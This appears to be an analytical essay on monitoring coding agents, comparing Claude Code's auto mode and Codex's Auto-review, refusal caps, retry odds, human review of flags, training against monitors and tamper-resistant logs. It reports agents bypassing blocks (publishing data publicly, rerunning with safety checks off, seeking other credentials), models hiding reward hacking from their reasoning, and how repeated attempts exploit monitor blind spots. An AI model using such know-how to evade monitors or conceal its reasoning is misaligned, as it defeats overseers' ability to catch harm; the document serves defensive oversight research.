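Claude Code's monitor is part of a setting called auto mode. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier before they run. The classifier first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the classifier reads, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

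Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorized.

| Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks an action from ordinary use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses a real overeager action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses a synthetic attempt to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

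The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The slower stage clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter caught. The 17% estimate rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Codex's monitor, Auto-review, reviews fewer of the agent's actions. The agent works in a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it, such as using the network or editing files elsewhere. In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. A separate agent judges the remaining requests.

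This reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer rated most of the additional missed actions too minor to refuse. The reviewer refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, since users sometimes approve commands they don't understand.

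These figures don't show which monitor is better, because the companies used different test cases. OpenAI's cases of overreach were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions, where a dangerous action tends to look like a reasonable next step.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons for a refusal. According to OpenAI's documentation, it also instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user.

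When Anthropic launched auto mode, Claude received a reason for each refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reason in most sessions is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". An agent learns less from a rule name, which makes the refusal less useful to honest agents as well as dishonest ones.

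Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists another change to this message. In version 2.1.281, from late September, the message told Claude that a refusal covered the outcome and not only the exact command. Anthropic reversed the change on October 7 without giving a reason.

The broader wording was closer to OpenAI's, and it addressed the problem of variants, since an agent that thinks a refusal covers only one command may look for another with the same effect. But it could also have discouraged legitimate alternatives. For example, if the classifier refuses a force push, which overwrites the history of shared code, an ordinary push might deliver the same update without overwriting anything. An agent that considered the whole outcome forbidden would not try it. Under either wording, the message only instructs the agent, so the classifier still has to judge whatever the agent does next.

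A retry is the right response to some refusals because it supplies information that was missing the first time. If a delete command identifies a folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't see, the classifier refuses it. Claude can clear that block by running the command again with the full path written out. The FDA similarly wants a reason to think a retest will be more informative than the original test.

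### The case for letting the agent continue

In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of refusals. Stopping at every refusal would have thrown away that work or required a person to restart it.

Ending the session would also make false alarms far more disruptive. At auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate, a harmless session with 200 reviewed actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. When the agent can continue, each false alarm adds only one step. This matters in practice because about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

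However, some of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's examples were second attempts. In one session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with the check turned off. A third agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials. In each case, the agent tried to get around an ordinary technical failure. An agent that treats a monitor's refusal as another technical failure may do the same, which is why both companies limit how long it can continue.

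### What the caps limit

After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The session total resets to zero only when it reaches 20.

Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Both counts apply within a single turn, meaning the agent's work in response to one message. Any result other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals.

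The table shows the probability that a monitor misses at least one bad action before a cap takes effect, assuming its errors are independent and its miss rate is the same on every attempt.

| Monitor and test cases | Miss rate | Three attempts | Attempts up to the larger cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 17% | 43% | 98% (20 attempts) |
| Auto mode, synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 16% | 69% (20 attempts) |
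| Auto-review, synthetic overreach | 9.7% | 26% | 64% (10 attempts) |
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injection | 0.7% | 2% | 7% (10 attempts) |

Anthropic's account of the 17% makes it doubtful that the classifier's decisions are independent across retries. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorized a force push. That request stays in the conversation, so the classifier will probably interpret it the same way on a retry and repeat its decision, whether right or wrong. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

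If the agent tries the same action three times, the real figure is therefore probably between 17% and 43%. If it tries three different actions, the figure could be closer to 43%, or higher if the agent learns from each refusal which kinds of action the classifier tends to allow.

A test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also suggests that many misses are consistent. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Extra information would not have helped this much if the original misses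 had been due to chance.

False alarms also seem to repeat. If they were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce three in a row about once in 16 million sets of three, and a harmless agent would average 5,000 reviewed actions before reaching 20 false alarms. Anthropic says repeated refusals usually happen because the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems. The cap is useful then too, because a person can supply the missing fact.

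In ordinary work, the agent usually does other things between refusals, and each approval resets the consecutive count, so the larger caps often matter more than the limit of three in a row. Auto mode's cap of 20 applies to the total number of refusals. Auto-review's cap of ten in 50 limits how frequent refusals can be, so a long turn could contain many more than ten.

### When nobody is there to ask

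At launch, auto mode ended an unattended run that reached either cap, since there was no user to consult. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude now keeps working in such a run without taking the refused action, unless the developer has provided another way to ask for permission.

Other recent changes keep unattended agents going. Since September, Claude Code has waited two minutes for an answer before refusing certain dangerous delete commands and giving Claude a hint about how to rewrite them. In November, Anthropic added a setting that refuses anything that would otherwise wait for a person, then lets the turn continue.

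This is convenient for someone who leaves an agent running overnight, and a false alarm no longer wastes the whole run. But without a cap, the agent can keep trying indefinitely. At the 5.7% miss rate for attempts to send data out, 50 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one miss.

Codex still interrupts the turn when it reaches a cap. In an unattended run, the effect of this depends on what starts the next turn. If a program starts it automatically, the agent continues with both counts reset to zero.

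### When the cap calls a person

A cap that hands the decision to a person depends on that person's judgment. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The overlap between the testers' decisions and auto mode's is more informative for judging a cap. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, and the testers had approved 800 of those. If users were equally careless after a cap, they would let through 85% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had correctly refused. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have reduced the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%.

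Users would probably do better than this. A pause after several refusals is itself a warning, whereas the testers saw the dangerous command among routine prompts. The testers also became less careful over time, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone using auto mode sees far fewer prompts and may pay more attention to each one. The study didn't test prompts that follow a refusal, so how much better users would do is unknown.

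Both products also let users overrule a refusal. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action. The reviewer still examines the retry, with the user's approval as added context. In Claude Code, the user can approve the action by picking it from a list of recent refusals. Since October 30, Claude Code has not accepted approval of an action that the user can't read in full.

### Forty-two successes in how many scenarios?

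In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared the two products. Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results in August. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, and never against three Claude models in auto mode.

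An attack success rate of 5.83% over 720 attempts is 42 successes. The average alone doesn't show how many scenarios they came from.

| How the 42 successes are distributed | Scenarios with at least one success | Share of the 72 |
|---|---|---|
| As concentrated as possible | 5 | 7% |
| Same 5.83% chance on every attempt, independently | about 33 | 45% |
| No more than one in any scenario | 42 | 58% |

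An attacker with a single attempt has the same chance of success in each of these cases. With ten attempts, the chance of success in a randomly chosen scenario ranges from 7% to 58%. The cases also call for different fixes. OpenAI could study five scenarios and fix whatever they have in common, but 42 scenarios in which the monitor fails one time in ten would suggest that it is unreliable in general.

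Confidence in the Claude result also depends on whether the attempts were independent. For any one model, if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 72 observations, and attempts could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

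The result is also weak evidence about auto mode's monitor, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. With permission checks turned off, attacks on them succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore seems to have stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Sol. That is far below its 99.3% on OpenAI's synthetic prompt injections, but the attacks were different, and some may have succeeded through actions that didn't need approval, which the reviewer wouldn't have seen.

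Trajectory Labs used Codex version 0.144.5, which was current on July 17. Shortly before Anthropic published the results, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new version could change the results. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, without the protections built into either company's browser extension. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the comparison.

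Other published figures also depend on the unit counted. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 96.1% of a harder set of cases, but they count a run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any one of its actions, so a run with many suspicious steps gives the reviewer many chances. That measure suits an overseer who investigates after a single refusal, but it is less informative about whether the reviewer would stop the particular step that does the damage.

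### One alarm threshold for ten attempts

Gao had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, make ten attempts at each case from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the material an agent reads contains hostile instructions. Several monitors scored every attempt just before the agent's next step, predicting whether the agent would go on to carry out the hostile instruction. Some of the monitors used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

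One of these monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, which means it would score a randomly chosen unsafe attempt higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 92% of the time. Gao set an alarm threshold intended to flag a safe attempt in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The study's three main monitors each caught one or two.

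Detection can be this poor despite a high AUROC because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, while the threshold depends only on the safe attempts that look most suspicious. False alarms add up over ten attempts, so the threshold has to be high, and most unsafe attempts score below it.

Gao also recalculated the results with fewer attempts per case. The table shows these results for a monitor that used only the visible history, at the same 5% setting.

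| Attempts per case | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| 3 | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| 5 | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| 10 | 2 of 38 (5%) |

More attempts should have made detection easier, because catching any one unsafe attempt was enough, but the stricter threshold more than canceled that advantage. An overseer could choose a looser threshold. At the 10% setting, the main monitors caught 20 to 22 of the 38 cases, but they also raised false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases.

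The numbers are small, and the 38 unsafe cases fell short of the study's planned minimum of 40. Gao did the recalculation after seeing the main results. The study covered one small agent and one kind of attack, and it scored all ten attempts even if an early one set off the alarm, whereas a real system might stop there. Still, the mechanism would apply to any monitor that has to keep false alarms rare over a series of attempts.

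### Who reads the flags afterwards

When AI companies review their own agents' transcripts offline, they get a second chance to notice an action that a live monitor missed, or a long series of refusals that never reached a cap.

People see very little of this material. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's published figures to estimate that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of them. It puts the share of OpenAI's internal coding runs that people review at 0.001% to 0.01%.

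If Anthropic picked those 50 at random, there would be a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone would read any given flagged transcript, and an agent with 100 flagged transcripts would have only a 5% chance that anyone would read any of them. But automated filters and AI-written summaries determine what people see, so the selection isn't random. Reading 50 might be enough if the filters rank the worst cases first, but poor filters would discard serious cases before anyone saw them.

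GovAI's review concludes that outsiders can't tell which is happening. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. But the share of these attacks that a monitor flags measures only the first step. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep half of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of the attacks they receive, the whole process catches 36%.

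OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious misbehavior. The monitor could still miss all subtle misbehavior. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about this kind of monitoring.

GovAI wants each company to publish the share of outputs it monitors, how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers, and how many of those the reviewers escalate. It also wants companies to publish the delay between an attack and its detection, which determines how many more attempts an agent can make before anyone responds. It asks companies to make their synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because results from unrealistic attacks mean little.

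*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a pilot by the evaluation group METR covered most of the questions about which activity a company's internal monitors see and how accurate those monitors are. It recommends that future assessments also examine whether flags reach the right people in time to prevent harm, and cautions that any findings may soon be out of date because companies keep changing their monitoring.

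Since October 15, Claude Code has been able to include the classifier's verdict and the rule behind each refusal in the activity logs that organizations collect. An organization could use these logs to count refusals across sessions, which auto mode's own counters don't do.

The live monitor's memory is less dependable. If a user tells Claude not to push any code, the classifier rereads that message in the conversation at every check. But Claude Code condenses conversations that grow too long, and the message can disappear. The restriction is then missing from the classifier's input, much as it would be after a partial reset. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write the restriction as a fixed rule, which Claude Code enforces even if the message is gone.

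## Is training against a monitor a form of retrying?

Reinforcement learning repeats each task many times from the same starting point and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If a monitor's verdict counts toward the score, every attempt also tests what gets past the monitor. A model in training can face the same monitor hundreds of thousands of times, while a deployed coding agent may get three refusals before someone steps in.

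Each training attempt begins with an empty conversation, so the model has no memory of earlier ones. But those attempts have changed its weights, while the monitor usually judges each attempt as if it were the first. An agent has the same advantage when it remembers an attempt that a sandbox reset has erased from the monitor's log.

Training is therefore a form of retrying, and an unusually effective one. Suppose the model attempts each of 10,000 tasks 64 times during a run. If it uses a particular disguise by chance once in 10,000 attempts, the disguise will come up about 64 times, and each success will make it more common. The model doesn't have to intend this. It also keeps what it has learned when it is deployed, so its first attempt there may already benefit from 640,000 earlier ones.

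### Why rare, heavy penalties teach slowly

Checking every training attempt thoroughly may take too many resources, so an overseer might spot-check some and raise the penalty to compensate, as Becker's condition for deterring offenders suggests. If the overseer wants to deduct an average of *F* points per violation and catches each violation with probability *p*, the penalty should be *F*/*p*, because *p* × *F*/*p* = *F*.

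The average stays the same, but the penalties become more erratic. The penalty is *F*/*p* with probability *p* and zero otherwise, so its average square is *p* × (*F*/*p*)², or *F*²/*p*. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

*F*²(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The table shows the effect when *F* is two points.

| Chance of catching a shortcut | Penalty | Average cost | Variance | Chance that 20 shortcuts all escape |
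|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 36 | 12% |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 396 | 82% |

If a shortcut earns one point more than honest work, it loses a point on average in every row. A person who knew the audit rate and the penalty could work this out in advance, but the training software learns only from the penalties it actually applies. If one round of training includes 20 shortcuts, a 1% audit rate leaves an 82% chance that none of them is penalized, in which case the round makes shortcuts more likely.

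Averaging over enough attempts eventually overcomes the noise from random audits. Estimating the average penalty with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 900 shortcuts at the 10% audit rate and 9,900 at the 1% rate. If the model takes a shortcut in only one attempt out of 100, this requires about 90,000 and 990,000 attempts, respectively.

A penalty of 200 also makes every step in the penalized attempt less likely, including the harmless ones. Training software often limits extreme scores for this reason, but a limit also lowers the average penalty the overseer was counting on. If no penalty can exceed 20 points, a 1% audit rate gives an average penalty of at most 0.2 points, which is too little to deter the shortcut.

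Some training methods rescale scores by comparing a group of attempts at the same task. If 15 of 16 attempts score the same and the other receives a penalty, raising that penalty from 20 points to 200 has no effect, because the penalized attempt ends up 3.9 standard deviations below the average either way.

A simpler option for an overseer who can run extra attempts is to train only on the audited ones. The model then loses exactly two points for every shortcut the auditor recognizes. At a 10% audit rate, the model has to make ten attempts for each one used in training.

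### How training finds a blind spot

A monitor's random misses and its consistent misses have very different effects on training. Suppose one monitor has a 10% chance of missing any given shortcut, while another always detects nine kinds of shortcut and always misses a tenth. The model starts out working honestly in 99% of attempts and using each of the ten kinds of shortcut in 0.1%. Honest work earns half a point on average, a shortcut earns one point, and a flagged attempt loses two.

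Against the first monitor, every kind of shortcut averages −0.8 points. Against the second, nine kinds average −1 and the tenth earns 1 point, so the average across all ten is also −0.8. The table assumes that each round of training doubles the odds of a higher-scoring behavior over a lower-scoring one for every point of difference in their average scores.

| Rounds of training | Attempts with a shortcut, random misses | Attempts with a shortcut, one kind always missed | Attempts flagged, one kind always missed |
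|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.005% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 51% | under 0.001% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 97% | under 0.001% |

By the tenth round, shortcuts have tripled with the second monitor, but an overseer who watched only the flags would think that both monitors had solved the problem. The model has switched from shortcuts that the second monitor missed 10% of the time to ones it misses nearly 100% of the time.

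Exact retries in deployment exploit a monitor's random misses. Training instead favors behavior that the monitor misses consistently, because that behavior is rewarded every time. If the monitor misses a behavior only occasionally, the more frequent penalties outweigh the rewards from those misses, as long as the penalties are large enough. Real monitors seem to have many consistent misses, as Apollo's tests of auto mode suggested.

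Training can strengthen the tenth kind of shortcut only if the model occasionally tries it. A blind spot that the model never finds stays harmless, at least during training. But the scores reveal the monitor's verdict on every attempt, so information that a denial cap would limit keeps leaking for the whole run.

### The penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and this reasoning sometimes openly describes a plan to cheat. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. A penalty that teaches a model to keep its plans out of its reasoning could therefore make cheating much harder for an overseer to detect.

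This happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of training Argon or any other production model.

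During training, terms associated with reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut the designers didn't want) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of hacks, and a monitor catches exactly the hacks that the model mentions. For every 100 hacks at the start, the monitor would catch about 89 and miss 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, and the monitor would catch 80 and miss 46. Missed hacks would have roughly quadrupled, even though an overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

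Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. The model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate throughout that run, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other one. The penalty didn't necessarily cause the 26% rise in hacking, since models can learn more hacks during training anyway.

Researchers had predicted the silence. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that penalizing a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning could teach it to cheat without writing them down. That July, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Dragan, called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They came from rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from government and independent organizations.

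In October, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) repeated the warning that readable reasoning could disappear if developers changed the rewards in reinforcement learning or adopted designs that let models reason without words. It also gave a reason for hope about sufficiently hard tasks, where models have to write out their reasoning to succeed and so have less room to hide it. But a simple shortcut, such as deleting a failing test, may need no written planning.

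### Should verdicts count toward the score?

One argument for using a monitor's verdicts in training is that leaving them out of the score rewards cheating the monitor has detected. The company would then be strengthening behavior it already knows is bad.

There is some evidence that penalties help. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained models on short programming problems, mathematics problems and formal proofs. Hacking increased more slowly when the score included a monitor's verdict than when it depended on the task alone. But the models still learned to hack and, at the same time, to disguise their reasoning. The monitor became less accurate in all three settings.

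The same experiments also weaken the case for keeping the monitor's verdict out of the training score. In the mathematics and proof settings, the reasoning became misleading and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the score did not include the verdict. Including it made both changes faster and larger. Leaving it out may therefore only slow the monitor's decline in usefulness.

A little accidental grading of a model's written reasoning may not do much harm. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that it had graded this reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite its policy against doing so. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read those models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept the policy because it still expects that enough grading would make the reasoning less reliable.

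The best argument for that policy is that a monitor with no influence on training still provides independent evidence, like an unused holdout set. Once verdicts count toward the score, flags could fall because the model behaves better or because it hides bad behavior better, and the monitor can't distinguish the two. A company could train against one monitor and keep another in reserve, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so a disguise that works on the first may also work on the second.

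Some of the disagreement depends on what the score rewards. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* also tried rewarding the model for reasoning that carries information about its final output, which doesn't require anyone to label hacks. On the programming and mathematics problems, the monitor ended up nearly as accurate as it did with a reward that used the correct labels, and on the proofs it stayed accurate during training. This reward encourages the model to make its behavior easier to read, whereas an ordinary penalty encourages it to look innocent. However, a model with readable reasoning can still hack, so the overseer would need another way to discourage hacking.

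The question matters less for monitors that look only at actions. Reinforcement learning has to score something, and a test that checks whether a program works is already a monitor of sorts. A model can learn to game that test too, but a penalty on its actions doesn't directly reward it for hiding its reasons. For now, it seems better to keep verdicts on written reasoning out of the score. Including them in these experiments only slowed the rise in hacking, and it made the monitor that would have detected the hacking less accurate.

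### What companies do with the flags

Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also aims to avoid this, but the earlier accidents show that a policy alone doesn't guarantee it. An automated system found those accidents, some only after the models were released.

Both companies still want to know what their models do during training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Its system starts with probes that read a model's internal activations. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow, and people respond to the findings. OpenAI wants to do this without giving models an incentive to obscure their reasoning or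 evade the monitors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training as one way the company measures alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

Monitor verdicts can still influence training when they are left out of the score, because developers act on what they read. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, all of which have learned a harmful shortcut, and releases one that the monitor hasn't flagged. With the running example's probabilistic monitor, there is again a 65% chance that at least one will pass. By selecting an unflagged version, the developers retry on the model's behalf. Ten attempts reveal far less about a monitor than 640,000 do, but developers who keep adjusting a model until the flags stop are slowly training against the monitor by hand.

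The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, argues that finding and correcting failures can work if developers look for the underlying problem, but that patching each new symptom creates a "time bomb". For instance, if a model cheats because a task can't be completed honestly, developers can repair the task. That removes the reward for every form of cheating, including forms the monitor would have missed. If they penalize only the form it flagged, the model can still gain reward by cheating in other ways.

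Written reasoning may become harder to monitor even if a company never grades it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. A model that is good at either has more ways to misbehave without revealing it in its written reasoning. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. These are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that monitoring will get harder as models become more capable.

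Developers can also overlook the change. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

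## Which monitoring designs hold up when the agent can try again?

A monitor that makes random mistakes can still withstand repeated attempts if each attempt leaves a record the agent can't erase, such as a count of refusals, a stored verdict, or a log entry that someone will review later. The refusal caps in current coding agents are one example.

Suppose an agent makes up to ten bad attempts. The first four designs in the table use the probabilistic monitor, with a 10% miss rate, and the fifth uses the spot-check, with a 10% audit rate. The last column assumes that a harmless agent makes ten requests and that each examination has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a request. All errors are independent.

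| Design | Result over ten bad attempts | Further assumptions | Cost over ten harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, fresh coins | 65% chance that one gets through | Refusals have no consequences | 40% chance of a refusal, which a retry usually clears |
| Cap of three refusals | 27% chance that one gets through | The agent can't reset the count or start again elsewhere | 1% chance of reaching the cap |
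| Stop at the first refusal | 10% chance that one gets through | The agent can't return in a new session | 40% chance of stopping the agent |
| One fixed verdict per action | 10% chance if the agent repeats one action, 65% if it tries ten unrelated variants | The monitor recognizes repeats | 40% chance of a refusal, which no retry will clear |
| Delayed review of a random tenth, with lasting records | All ten go through, with a 65% chance that reviewers examine at least one | Reviewers recognize every bad action they examine, and the agent can't erase the record | 5% chance of a false flag |

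In the table, 65% is the agent's chance of success against a monitor with no memory, but under delayed review it is the chance that reviewers catch the agent. They catch it only after its actions have taken effect, so delayed review works best against harm that takes many steps.

Stopping at the first refusal gives the agent much less chance of succeeding than a cap of three does, but it also stops 40% of harmless agents within ten requests. The cap stops very few harmless agents in a session that short, but over 100 harmless requests, the chance of at least three false alarms is 88%.

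### Records that a reset can't reach

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent is restored to an earlier state but the services it uses are not. A coding agent made payments through a simulated bank, which rejected duplicates by checking each payment's reference number. After a payment went through, the software restored the agent to its state just before the payment. The agent paid again with a newly generated reference number, so the bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

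In the second test, a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. When the server checked only that the approval was genuine, the reuse succeeded both times. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. These were small tests with one model, but the list would work against any agent because rewinding the agent doesn't affect the server.

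Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a similar record of every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the record. If the request was essentially the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the old result back instead of repeating the action. If it was different, the system would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work. They haven't built this yet, and the model could make mistakes that an agent might exploit. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll an agent back, so there is little other research on this.

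According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to an ordinary file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log rejected plans as well as actions, which would help reviewers see what an agent considered before it found something that worked.

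A common way to detect tampering is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. But a chain alone can't reveal a reset, because an earlier copy of the log has no broken links. To detect one, the overseer has to keep the latest hash outside the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this by posting hashes to a blockchain. It protects the events it records but can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

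A log can lose events without any tampering. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), 9.66% of records silently disappeared when two programs wrote to the log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. If reviewers sampled a tenth of the entries in a log that had lost 31% at random, they would audit only 6.9% of actions. Their chance of examining at least one of ten bad actions would fall from 65% to 51%. An overseer who runs many copies of an agent should therefore test the log under the same load.

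Complete logs also create a privacy risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that they may contain personal data and an agent's full reasoning, which makes them worth stealing.

### Counting refusals as evidence

With a cap of three attempts, the agent's 27% chance of success consists of a 10% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 17% chance of passing after one or two refusals. If someone reviews every session that contains a refusal, the agent avoids review only when it passes on the first attempt. But 40% of harmless sessions with ten requests also contain a refusal, so the overseer needs a way to decide how many refusals are suspicious.

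One approach is to set a total error allowance and divide it among the checks. Suppose the overseer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over a whole session. If the number of checks isn't known in advance, check number *i* can use 5%/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which gives the first check 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of a false alarm stays within that limit however the errors at different checks are related. Clinical trials often divide their allowance among planned looks at the data. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025) notes that evidence emerging between those looks may have to wait for the next one.

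An overseer can divide an allowance for misses in the same way, so that the monitor becomes stricter each time an agent resubmits a refused action. If the total allowance is 10%, the miss rate could be 5% on the first attempt, 1.7% on the second and 0.8% on the third. The agent could then retry forever with at most a 10% chance of ever succeeding. Honest agents would meet the stricter settings only after a refusal. But the monitor would have to achieve these miss rates on every bad action, which is impossible if it has blind spots.

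Dividing an allowance also treats each check separately, so several mildly suspicious results may never add up to an alarm. E-values avoid this by combining evidence across checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as a gambler's winnings from betting against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the agent is harmless. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each of the monitor's verdicts. If the agent is harmless, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so an overseer who raises an alarm at $20 will falsely accuse at most 5% of harmless agents, however long they run. For a false-alarm allowance of α, the threshold is 1/α.

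Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this kind of continuous checking. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, will eventually get a false alarm.

Suppose the overseer is worried about an agent that attempts something bad in one action out of five. The monitor would flag 90% of its bad actions and 5% of the rest, which is 22% of all its actions. It would flag 5% of a harmless agent's actions. Each flag multiplies the gambler's money by 22/5, or 4.4, and each pass multiplies it by 78/95, or about 0.82.

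| Action | Verdict | Gambler's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | $4.40 |
| 2 | Pass | $3.61 |
| 3 | Pass | $2.97 |
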